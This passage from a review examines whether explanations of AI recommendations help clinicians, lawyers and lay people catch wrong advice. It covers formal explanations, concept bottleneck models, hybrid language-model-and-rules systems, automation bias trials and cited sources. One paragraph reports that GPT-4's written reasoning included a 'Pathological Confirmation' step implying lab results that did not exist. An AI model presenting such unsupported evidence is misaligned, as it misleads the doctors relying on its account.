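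People may also fail to benefit from a model they can read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight facts about the apartment. For each apartment used to compare the groups, everyone saw the same facts and almost always the same prediction.

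People who saw the formula that used two facts were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a black box that used eight, even though following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last apartment was chosen to test whether participants would correct a bad prediction. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average.

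Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants gave their own estimates before seeing the model, and those shown the formula corrected the mistake better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. A hospital could copy both measures cheaply by asking for the doctor's opinion before showing the model's recommendation and flagging patients who differ from those in the training data.

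The participants were not property experts, and in the first two experiments they were paid the same amount regardless of accuracy. Higher pay made people check more carefully in the maze experiments, so a doctor with a patient's safety at stake might read a formula more carefully than these participants did.

### Explanations with a guarantee

Rudin's claim that every post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere applies to explanations that imitate the whole model. An explanation of one output can be exact without reproducing everything else the model does. Researchers call one such type a *formal* or *abductive explanation*. *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (2026), which applies the method to medical AI, defines it as a minimal set of facts about a patient that guarantees the model's decision. In symbols, a set S of inputs guarantees the output for patient x if

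f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that has the same values as x on S

The set is minimal if removing any input from it destroys the guarantee.

Suppose a learned model issues a pneumonia warning if a patient has low oxygen, or has both a fever and an opacity on the X-ray. A patient has all three. A simple method, described in *Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking and Diversity* (2026), starts with all the patient's values and tries to remove them one at a time:

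1. Let the oxygen level vary. Fever and opacity still guarantee the warning, so oxygen can go.
2. Let the fever vary too. A patient with an opacity, normal oxygen and no fever gets no warning, so fever must stay.
3. Let the opacity vary instead. A patient with a fever, normal oxygen and no opacity gets no warning, so the opacity must stay.

The explanation is "fever and opacity". If the method removes fever first, the explanation is "low oxygen" alone. Both are minimal because neither contains anything unnecessary, but only the second is the smallest possible. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) points out that finding the smallest explanation is generally harder because it requires searching among all the minimal ones.

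The smallest explanation could save a doctor time. If the oxygen reading is correct, the model will still give the warning even if the fever and opacity are mistakes, so the doctor has only one value to check. But this guarantee, like a SHAP score, describes the model and doesn't show whether the patient has pneumonia.

The amount of computation required is a serious limit. Each step has to establish that no combination of the free inputs changes the output. Three yes-or-no inputs have only eight combinations, but 46 have about 70 trillion. Specialized programs can rule out many combinations at once, but large neural networks remain very difficult to check this way.

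Explanations can also become too long to read, partly because the guarantee must cover combinations of inputs that no real patient would have. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) discusses a looser version, where the chosen inputs only have to make the output very likely. In the example, an opacity alone leads to a warning in three of the four combinations of oxygen and fever. Such explanations can be far shorter, but they don't give the doctor the certainty that made the method attractive.

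### Naming the findings first

For images, one compromise is to make only part of the model readable. In a *concept bottleneck model*, a neural network first looks for named findings, such as "irregular border" or "several colours" in a photograph of a mole. A simple formula then calculates the diagnosis from those findings alone. The network remains a black box, but the dermatologist can compare each finding with the photograph, correct it and see whether the diagnosis changes.

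Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested such models with 705 members of the public. Some tasks involved spotting fraudulent emails, using findings such as "time pressure", and the others involved telling two species of sparrow apart, using findings such as "white throat". Each person saw ten items, and the model classified eight of them correctly.

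| What participants saw | Emails: accuracy | Sparrows: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and the findings | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with the option to correct findings | 83% | 83% |

Seeing the findings as well as the answer helped people only slightly overall, and the gains were not statistically significant. When the model was wrong about an email, people who saw the findings were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. Reviewers need this kind of improvement, but it was barely statistically significant, and there was no significant improvement when the model was wrong about a sparrow.

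About a third of the people who could correct findings never did. Excluding them raised that group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly better than with the answer alone. People who make corrections may simply be more careful, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails. People can reasonably disagree about whether an email creates time pressure, but not about whether a bird has a white throat.

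There is less evidence from experts. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) included people with expertise in dermatology. About half of their changes corrected the model's errors and the rest adjusted findings in other ways, but these participants reported giving little weight to the model's predictions. The study had no comparison group that worked without the model, as Bogani and colleagues point out.

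Correcting a model's findings can make its answer worse. *TRACE* (2026) describes a concept bottleneck model that uses brain scans to assess how a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, is responding to treatment. Replacing about five of the most important findings with the true values improved the model's answers sharply. But correcting more than two randomly chosen findings made its answers worse than correcting none. Some findings depend on others, so a corrected tumour size may contradict an uncorrected percentage of growth. Software could prevent this by recalculating every finding that depends on the corrected one.

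### Letting a language model fill in the form

Rule-based systems can't use free text directly, so someone has to turn a patient's notes or a contract into facts that the rules can use. In a *hybrid system*, a language model does this translation and a conventional program applies the rules. Some hybrids also use the language model to translate the guideline or statute into rules.

Suppose a hospital uses a hybrid for apixaban, and a patient's notes contain the phrase "weight down from 66 kg to 58". The system works as follows:

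1. The language model reads the notes and fills in a form: atrial fibrillation, age 82, weight 66 kg, creatinine 1.1 mg/dL.
2. The program applies the FDA rule. Only age meets a condition for the lower dose, so it recommends 5 mg.
3. The language model turns the result into a paragraph for the doctor.

The doctor can retrace the derivation in the second step, as with any rule-based system. Here the derivation is correct, but the dose is wrong because the model copied the old weight in the first step. A doctor could spot this error quickly if the form showed the phrase each value came from.

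Something missing from the form is harder to spot. If the notes mention itraconazole and the language model overlooks it, every fact and step on the screen will still be correct. The third step can also introduce errors, since the paragraph may not match the derivation. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) describes a system for judicial decisions in which a language model combines the program's result with principles of interpretation and similar cases before users see it. To check the ruling, a judge would also need the original derivation.

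### How often the translation is wrong

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) directly compared two ways of applying a guideline, a language model and a rule program. The paper's system, MedDEx, recommends treatment for lung cancer. Given the same patient facts and cancer stage, the rule program chose the same part of the guideline as the patient's clinicians in 79.9% of cases, while the language model did so in 59.5% at best. Asking the language model to reason step by step didn't help.

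MedDEx was weakest at reading the records. It got the exact stage of a lung cancer, which is based on the tumour's size and how far it has spread, right in only 18% to 32% of cases, depending on the language model and whether the record was in English or Chinese. In one test, the rule program agreed with the clinicians 67.0% of the time when given facts in a fixed format, but only 24.7% when given a free-text summary and a stage predicted by the language model. Lu and colleagues used three small language models, and the best current models would probably read records more accurately.

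Translating the guidelines themselves also causes errors. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) used a language model to turn 12 Chinese guidelines on a group of diabetes drugs into formal rules. An expert checked 565 of the rules and found 80.1% completely correct. More than half of the errors involved missing context. For example, a recommendation from a section on type 2 diabetes could become a rule for all patients because the sentence itself didn't mention diabetes. Other rules named the wrong drug, reversed a numerical threshold or turned "consider" into "recommend".

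A program then searched the rules for pairs that give conflicting advice about the same patient. The hybrid scored 0.861 and GPT-5 alone scored 0.298 on a scale that accounts for both missed conflicts and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The comparison is biased toward the hybrid because Xie and Du built the test from the hybrid's output after experts had corrected it, so the test may leave out conflicts that the hybrid never found.

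The performance of a hybrid system for US tax law depends heavily on who translates the rules. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) asked GPT-5 how much tax each person owed in 100 invented cases. They counted a case as unanswered if the translated program failed to run.

| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
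| GPT-5 calculates the tax itself | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 translates the statutes and the case, and a program calculates | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| People translate the statutes, GPT-5 translates the case with similar examples, and a program calculates | 86 | 9 | 5 |

The human translations of the statutes were correct, so the nine wrong answers in the last row must come from the facts of the cases. An answer of "no result" is useful to a reviewer, who then knows to do the work unaided. Accepting an answer only when the first and third methods agreed reduced the wrong answers to five, but left 24 cases unanswered. The researchers who built the dataset had edited the statutes to remove ambiguity, which a real court can't do.

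When ambiguity remains in a contract, a program may reject a conclusion that a lawyer might accept. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, had five language models translate clauses from confidentiality agreements into logic. A program then tested whether a conclusion followed from a clause, meaning that the clause could not be true while the conclusion was false. Suppose a clause allows a company to use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. A lawyer might conclude that the company may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. The program can't, because the clause doesn't establish that the agreement states the purpose. When the researchers relabelled 400 examples by this strict standard, they rejected 71 conclusions that the original labels had marked as following from the clause.

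With the program, accuracy ranged from 42.1% to 74.5%, depending on the language model. For two of the five models, always answering "undecided" would have been more accurate. Wang and colleagues also asked the models to produce the program's verdict themselves. The models were more accurate this way, at 58.6% to 83.0%, but they sometimes gave a verdict without carrying out the logic, and that verdict could differ from the program's. A judge who saw formulas followed by a verdict would reasonably assume that a program had derived the verdict from the formulas. The verdict and derivation should therefore come straight from the program.

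### Five ways to explain a recommendation

| Type | Faithfulness | What the reviewer can check | Coverage | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc explanation | Usually approximate, though formal explanations are exact | Whether the inputs it names are correct | Almost any learned model, but formal explanations only for smaller ones | A convincing account of the wrong cause |
| Written reasoning | Uncertain | Stated facts and sources | Almost any question that people can put into words | Leaving out what decided the answer |
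| Interpretable model | Exact | The inputs and the whole calculation, if it is short | Mostly tables of data; images only in part, through named findings | A misleading pattern in the data, such as the one for asthma |
| Rule-based system | Exact for the rules it applied | The facts, the rules and the derivation | Questions for which people have written rules | An outdated or mistranslated rule, or a term that needs human judgement |
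| Hybrid system | Exact for the derivation, uncertain for the translation | The derivation, and the extracted facts if they link to the record | Written rules applied to free text | A misread or missing fact, followed by a flawless derivation |

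## Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice?

Most of the experiments described so far tested members of the public. Researchers have since tested clinicians using heat maps, written reasoning, lists of possible diagnoses and warning lights. A trial can show whether any of these helps clinicians catch errors only if it reports the results for wrong recommendations separately, but some trials report only the average over right and wrong recommendations.

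### A model that looked at bones

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps meant to explain the predictions.

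One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows the model's heat map for a patient who did not have pneumonia. The bright areas are on the bones, whose density changes with age, and outside the lungs. Doctors know that pneumonia doesn't occur in the collarbone, so they should have been able to catch this error easily without understanding the model.

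The clinicians' accuracy without help was 73.0%. The table shows how many percentage points it rose or fell with each model.

| What clinicians saw | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Prediction and heat map | +4.4 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were about two points more accurate than those who didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heat maps may have helped somewhat. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left these clinicians less accurate than if they had ignored the model.

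Many of the clinicians may not have known what to look for. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% were unaware that models could be systematically biased. The researchers suggested that more training, or explanations in words instead of pictures, might help.

Heat maps also added little in an experiment described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* A model's predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. These averages don't show what happened when the model was wrong.

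### Skin photographs and persuasive text

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared explanations in words with explanations in pictures. In their first experiment, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 photographs as melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An image classifier recommended an answer for each photograph, with a confidence level, and was right for 10 of the 12.

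Some people saw only this answer. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a short text by the language model GPT-4V. The text was a post-hoc explanation, because GPT-4V had to justify an answer the classifier had already given. The table shows how each kind of help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| What people saw | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Overall |
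|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With text by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The text helped people most when the classifier was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. The extra harm compared with the bare answer was statistically significant. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would still choose the text. If the same rates held for other classifiers, the text would give higher average accuracy than the bare answer whenever the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time. But more users would follow each of the classifier's mistakes, including any in which it called a melanoma harmless.

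GPT-4V more often pointed to ambiguous features than invented them, which it rarely did. When the classifier mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, GPT-4V cited the mole's asymmetry, writing, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, but people without training couldn't judge whether this mole was uneven enough to matter. Three dermatologists rated the explanations' quality. When the classifier was right, people did better with poor text than with poor heat maps or poorly matched photographs, which suggests that they weren't judging the text by its quality.

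### Did training protect the physicians?

Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care physicians to look at 12 photographs of skin diseases and type in their three most likely diagnoses for each. The classifier was right about 79% of the time. The physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases without its help and in about a third with it.

Wrong recommendations had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical knowledge protected the physicians. In their view, a physician who already has a diagnosis in mind uses the explanation to test it, whereas a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

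But physicians who are right only 11.5% of the time rarely have a correct diagnosis that wrong advice could change. The 153 physicians saw about 380 wrong recommendations. If their unaided accuracy on those photographs was also 11.5%, they would have diagnosed only about 44 correctly without help. The researchers could observe even fewer of these correct diagnoses, because about half of the physicians saw the recommendation before answering. A physician could also replace one wrong diagnosis with the classifier's wrong diagnosis, which is over-reliance but doesn't reduce accuracy. The results therefore don't show that physicians would resist wrong advice about diseases they can normally recognize.

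A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task somewhat supports the idea that training helps. The researchers called participants deferential if they were right only when the classifier was right, and found more deferential people among the students. However, when the classifier is wrong, a student who doesn't recognize the disease will be wrong whether or not they follow it, so this measure doesn't separate deference from lack of knowledge. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate to begin with.

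None of the explanations made the physicians more accurate than the classifier's answer alone did. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the answer alone and 17.7 points with the text explanation, although the difference may be due to chance. The text did make the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the text and 0.08 without any help. This benefit remained when the classifier was wrong, whereas the other explanations then made confidence a worse guide. This could help patients, because a doctor who realizes a diagnosis is doubtful can order a biopsy or refer the patient to a dermatologist.

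### Written reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, report a more encouraging result. They recruited 101 US radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, for a total of 2,020 diagnoses. A control group worked without AI, and the others saw output from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats:

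- a *standard output* with one diagnosis and little or no explanation;
- a *list* of the five likeliest diagnoses in order, with a short comment on each;
- *written reasoning* that led step by step to one diagnosis.

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | Followed GPT-4 when it was right | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
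| List | 65% for the first diagnosis | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Written reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges show how often radiologists followed GPT-4 when its explanation was correct and when it was not. When GPT-4 reached a wrong diagnosis through reasoning, its explanation was always wrong too, so that cell has only one figure. Only the gain from written reasoning was statistically significant.

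Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognize and correct GPT-4's errors. The last column supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the standard output, and right diagnoses somewhat more often. The reasoning may therefore have persuaded them to accept good advice without helping them reject bad advice.

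The advice itself was also better. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 15 with the standard output. That extra right answer could account for up to five of the 7.2 points between the two groups of radiologists.

A case printed by Spitzer and colleagues shows how much the format of GPT-4's answer could change its advice. A 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and signs of cancer in the liver, lymph nodes and spine. The correct diagnosis was melanoma of the eye. In its written reasoning, GPT-4 diagnosed an eye melanoma that had spread. Its list of five diagnoses did not include melanoma. The list put another kind of cancer first and suggested that the mass near the eye might have spread from elsewhere. If radiologists did better on this case with the reasoning than with the list, that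 could simply be because the reasoning contained the right answer.

Most of the reasoning steps repeated facts from the description that the radiologists had already read. One step was headed "Pathological Confirmation", but the description contained no results from the tissue. It stated only that surgeons had removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue. The diagnosis was right, but a reader who trusted the heading would have thought a laboratory had confirmed it.

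Spitzer and colleagues tried in two ways to separate the effect of the format from that of GPT-4's accuracy. First, they looked only at cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. The radiologists' accuracy was then 89.6% with the standard output, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the reasoning, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. They note that this excludes cases in which AI made a larger difference. Second, they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, and the reasoning still had an advantage. The two analyses conflict, and GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, so one or two unusual cases could have influenced either result.

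The radiologists also gave only one answer per case, so the experiment can't provide an adoption rate or a resistance rate.

### Why the list misled people

Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses followed GPT-4's first one in 63% to 80% of the cases in which it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list can look complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses. But GPT-4 also made more mistakes when it gave a list, and some of them may have been harder to spot.

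Miller proposed that systems should show evidence for several possible diagnoses without recommending one. GPT-4 ranked its five diagnoses, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict his proposal. In the case of the woman with eye pain, GPT-4 labelled the first diagnosis as the best fit and explained why the others were less likely. The radiologists were in effect seeing a recommendation with arguments against the alternatives. A fairer test of Miller's idea would leave out the ranking, let the doctor add diagnoses, and show the evidence for and against each one.

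### Planted errors and a warning light

Doctors might catch more errors if they knew more about AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did.

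Half of the physicians had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in then scored the answers.

| Measure | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

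These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 23 points for reasoning and 29 points for the first diagnosis.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap arose because wrong advice misled physicians. Some may have ignored the wrong advice and done worse only because they lacked the good advice that helped the other group. Either way, the physicians did not reliably correct the planted errors, even after 20 hours of training.

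The same team then tested a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on benchmark tests, and saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case, both of which came from the average of three language models of different families.

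Physicians with the added information scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. A warning can show a doctor which cases need a closer look, but it doesn't explain the diagnosis, so the doctor still has to find the error in the usual way.

The overall score doesn't show whether the physicians rejected more wrong advice, or whether they also became too suspicious of correct advice. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. The light may work less well in practice, because the researchers inserted the errors, and other language models may detect inserted errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves.

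The wording of a general warning may matter too. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 university students to diagnose an imaginary disease from the colours in tissue samples. They told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and another that it was right 80% of the time. These statements mean the same thing, but the students told how often the AI was wrong followed fewer of its wrong recommendations. In a later experiment with a more general warning, people with AI still made more errors than people who worked alone. The students could do this task well without help, so the AI could add little, whereas it could help a doctor with a difficult case.

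### False reasons for an insulin dose

These experiments all changed the recommendation or how people saw it. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) kept the recommendations but replaced their explanations with false ones.

The system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. It also displays the ten feature attributions it ranks as most important, each for a single fact or a pair of facts. For example, if a patient's blood glucose after lunch rose when the lunchtime dose was cut, the explanation should show that this raised the next recommended dose.

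Eight clinicians set doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the recommended dose, and finally with the explanation as well. Their average error, measured against doses chosen by three specialists, fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89. The improvement after adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The clinicians saw the same cases each time, at least a week apart, so practice may also have helped. Their average confidence rose at each stage, from 7.2 to 7.8 to 8.5 out of 10.

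For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the explanations so that facts no longer matched their effects. For example, a high glucose reading might appear as a reason to lower the dose. Experts confirmed that these explanations were medically implausible, and the researchers didn't tell the clinicians about them. The system's benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for the four junior clinicians.

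The content of the explanations evidently affected the clinicians, since otherwise any list of reasons would have worked equally well. But the researchers measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence, which could count it as harm when a clinician sensibly became less confident after seeing an absurd reason. The study included only eight clinicians and ten cases, so the result is preliminary.

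A bad reason doesn't prove that the dose is wrong, so clinicians who noticed one would have had to work out the dose themselves. The junior clinicians were probably least able to do this.

### Making the reviewer answer first

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a system so that reviewers have to think about a problem before they can accept its recommendation. One method is to hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded their own answer. This should make it harder to adopt the system's answer without considering any other.

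Xu and colleagues tested whether answering before seeing a classifier's recommendation affects accuracy. In both of their experiments, half of the participants answered once before they saw the recommendation and again afterwards. The other half saw it from the start. To make the effort similar, they also answered twice, the second time with the recommendation hidden. The final accuracy of the two groups differed by two percentage points or less in each experiment, and neither difference was statistically significant.

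Seeing the recommendation first appeared to make people more deferential. Among lay people, the share who were right only when the classifier was right was 8.4 points higher on average, but this increase was not significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who saw text written by the language model. Xu and colleagues call the results "clear evidence" for asking the human first, which is too strong because final accuracy was about the same and their measure of deference partly reflects knowledge.

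Other research is mixed on whether clinicians should see the AI's recommendation before or after forming their own judgment. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians and found only one that tested the order. In that study, clinicians did better when they saw the recommendation first. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little benefit afterwards. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did, whether it was used as a first or a second opinion.

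These mixed results may arise partly because people who commit to an answer are less likely to change it, whether it is right or wrong. In the invented example from the beginning, a reviewer judged 100 cases. The reviewer was first wrong and the system right in 20 of them, and the reviewer was first right and the system wrong in 10. If cognitive forcing raised the resistance rate from 40% to 70% but lowered the adoption rate from 75% to 55%, the reviewer would keep three more right answers but miss four more corrections, so overall accuracy would fall by one percentage point.

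Answering first also takes time, because the doctor has to solve every case alone, which is the work a verifiable explanation is meant to save. In an emergency there may be no time for this. A hospital could require doctors to answer first only for dangerous decisions or for cases with a red warning light, but none of these trials tested such a combination.

Having clinicians answer before they see the AI's advice doesn't guarantee that they will reject wrong advice either. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues all answered alone first, yet they often gave up a right answer when the language model's answer contradicted it.

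Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes a variation in which the doctor first gives a possible diagnosis and the system then suggests other conditions. Prompting doctors to consider more conditions could make them less likely to cling to their first idea, but the approach would still need to be tested with both right and wrong suggestions.

### Where the experiments agree and conflict

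None of these trials clearly shows that explaining a recommendation makes clinicians reject more wrong advice. Explanations sometimes led people to accept more correct advice. The text explanation did so for lay people, and the written reasoning may have done so for radiologists. Supporting citations had a similar effect on the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' trial, but also made them less likely to resist wrong answers.

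Results in the wider research are more mixed. A review by Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, had no effect in six and made it worse in two. Three studies in the review found that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. In two others, clinicians trusted the system less after seeing its explanation for wrong advice.

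Differences in expertise explain some of the conflict. Jackson and colleagues cite two studies in which experts followed wrong advice less often than novices. But experience doesn't always protect clinicians enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which helped build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

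This effect is much larger than the one Xu and colleagues found for primary care physicians, probably in part because the radiologists started with far more right answers and so could lose more of them. The type of question also matters. When the only choices are melanoma and a harmless mole, rejecting the wrong answer leaves the right one. But a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis of a rare skin disease still has to find the right one among hundreds.

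The explanations also contained little that could prove a recommendation wrong. A heat map shows where a model responded, and GPT-4's reasoning mostly repeated facts that the radiologist already had. None of the trials tested an explanation like the apixaban one, which gives dated facts that a doctor can compare with a published rule. Their results therefore give strong reason to doubt heat maps and persuasive text, but weaker reason to doubt explanations that a clinician can check against an independent source.

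Systems in use may make mistakes much less often than those in the experiments. Lay people saw wrong recommendations for one in six photographs, and the trials in Pakistan planted errors in half of the cases. If a hospital's system were wrong 2% of the time, a doctor who used it for ten patients a day would see about one error every five working days, and might gradually stop looking for mistakes. Current language models are also much more capable than GPT-4, and their remaining mistakes may be harder for a doctor to recognize.

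Most of this evidence comes from written cases or photographs. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomized studies of diagnostic support from language models have used fixed descriptions or structured tasks, while doctors in a consultation are still gathering information. Xu and colleagues' physicians couldn't ask how long a rash had been there or examine the rest of the skin, which could have helped them catch a wrong recommendation. But with a real patient they would also have had less time and more interruptions, so these experiments can't show whether doctors would catch more or fewer errors in a clinic.

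## Do cited sources make a written recommendation checkable?

Most of the explanations in those trials gave clinicians nothing outside the system to check a recommendation against. A cited source could give them that. If a language model recommends a drug and links to a guideline, the doctor can read the guideline instead of trusting the model. Westlaw and LexisNexis, two major US legal research services, sell tools that answer lawyers' questions with links to sources.

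### How a system finds its sources

These tools use *retrieval-augmented generation*. The system searches a collection of documents, adds the passages it finds to the question, and has a language model write an answer that links to them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an open-book exam, because the model no longer has to rely only on what it learned in training.

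CORA, the dermatology system that Chanda and colleagues tested on physicians, also checks whether its search found enough:

1. A language model plans the search and may split the question into two or three narrower ones. For the questions in the physician study, it could search 72 European guidelines and a standard textbook.
2. The system retrieves the 50 passages closest in meaning to the question.
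3. The model judges whether these passages are enough to answer it. If not, it notes what is missing and searches again, up to three times in all.
4. Another program ranks the passages and sends the best ten to the model that writes the answer.
5. That model has instructions to answer only from these passages and to list the ones it used.

The search may miss the passage that matters, or the model may answer from memory and then list a passage on the same topic. The model writes the list of sources itself, so the list doesn't prove which passages shaped the answer.

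### Four questions about a citation

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A system answers yes and cites a federal rule of procedure. But the next paragraph of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so someone who read this answer on day 40 would wrongly give up.

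A reviewer who wants to rely on a citation has to settle four questions:

- **Does the source exist?** The rule is real.
- **Does it say what the answer claims?** It does set a limit of 30 days for ordinary civil cases.
- **Does it apply to this case?** No, because the other party is a federal agency. A source can also fail here because it comes from another state or is no longer in force.
- **Does the answer leave out contrary authority?** Yes, the paragraph that allows 60 days.

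The apixaban example included similar mistakes: a dosing rule for the wrong condition and an overlooked drug interaction.

Taranukhin and Shwartz want researchers to test whether the cited law supports every claim that could change what a reader does. To show that this differs from checking whether citations are real, they wrote 18 answers to six legal questions by hand. Some cited a real source on the right topic that supported only a narrower claim than the answer made. They designed the questions to produce such failures, so the exercise doesn't show how common these failures are. Refusing to answer also scored badly, because it withheld information the person needed.

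### What physicians did with CORA's citations

The 46 physicians in the CORA study came from 21 countries, and each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering alone, they saw CORA's answer and its sources, with the relevant sentences highlighted. They rated whether each source contained enough information to support CORA's answer, and could then change their own answers. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbook so that a famous name wouldn't influence the ratings.

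The physicians' average accuracy rose when they used CORA, although they changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. How often they adopted or resisted CORA's answers depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported the answer.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
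| Kept their own answer when it was right and CORA's was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up 17 right answers when CORA was wrong, and in 15 of those cases they had judged a citation supportive. (They lost the other six right answers when CORA was also right, so wrong advice can't explain those.)

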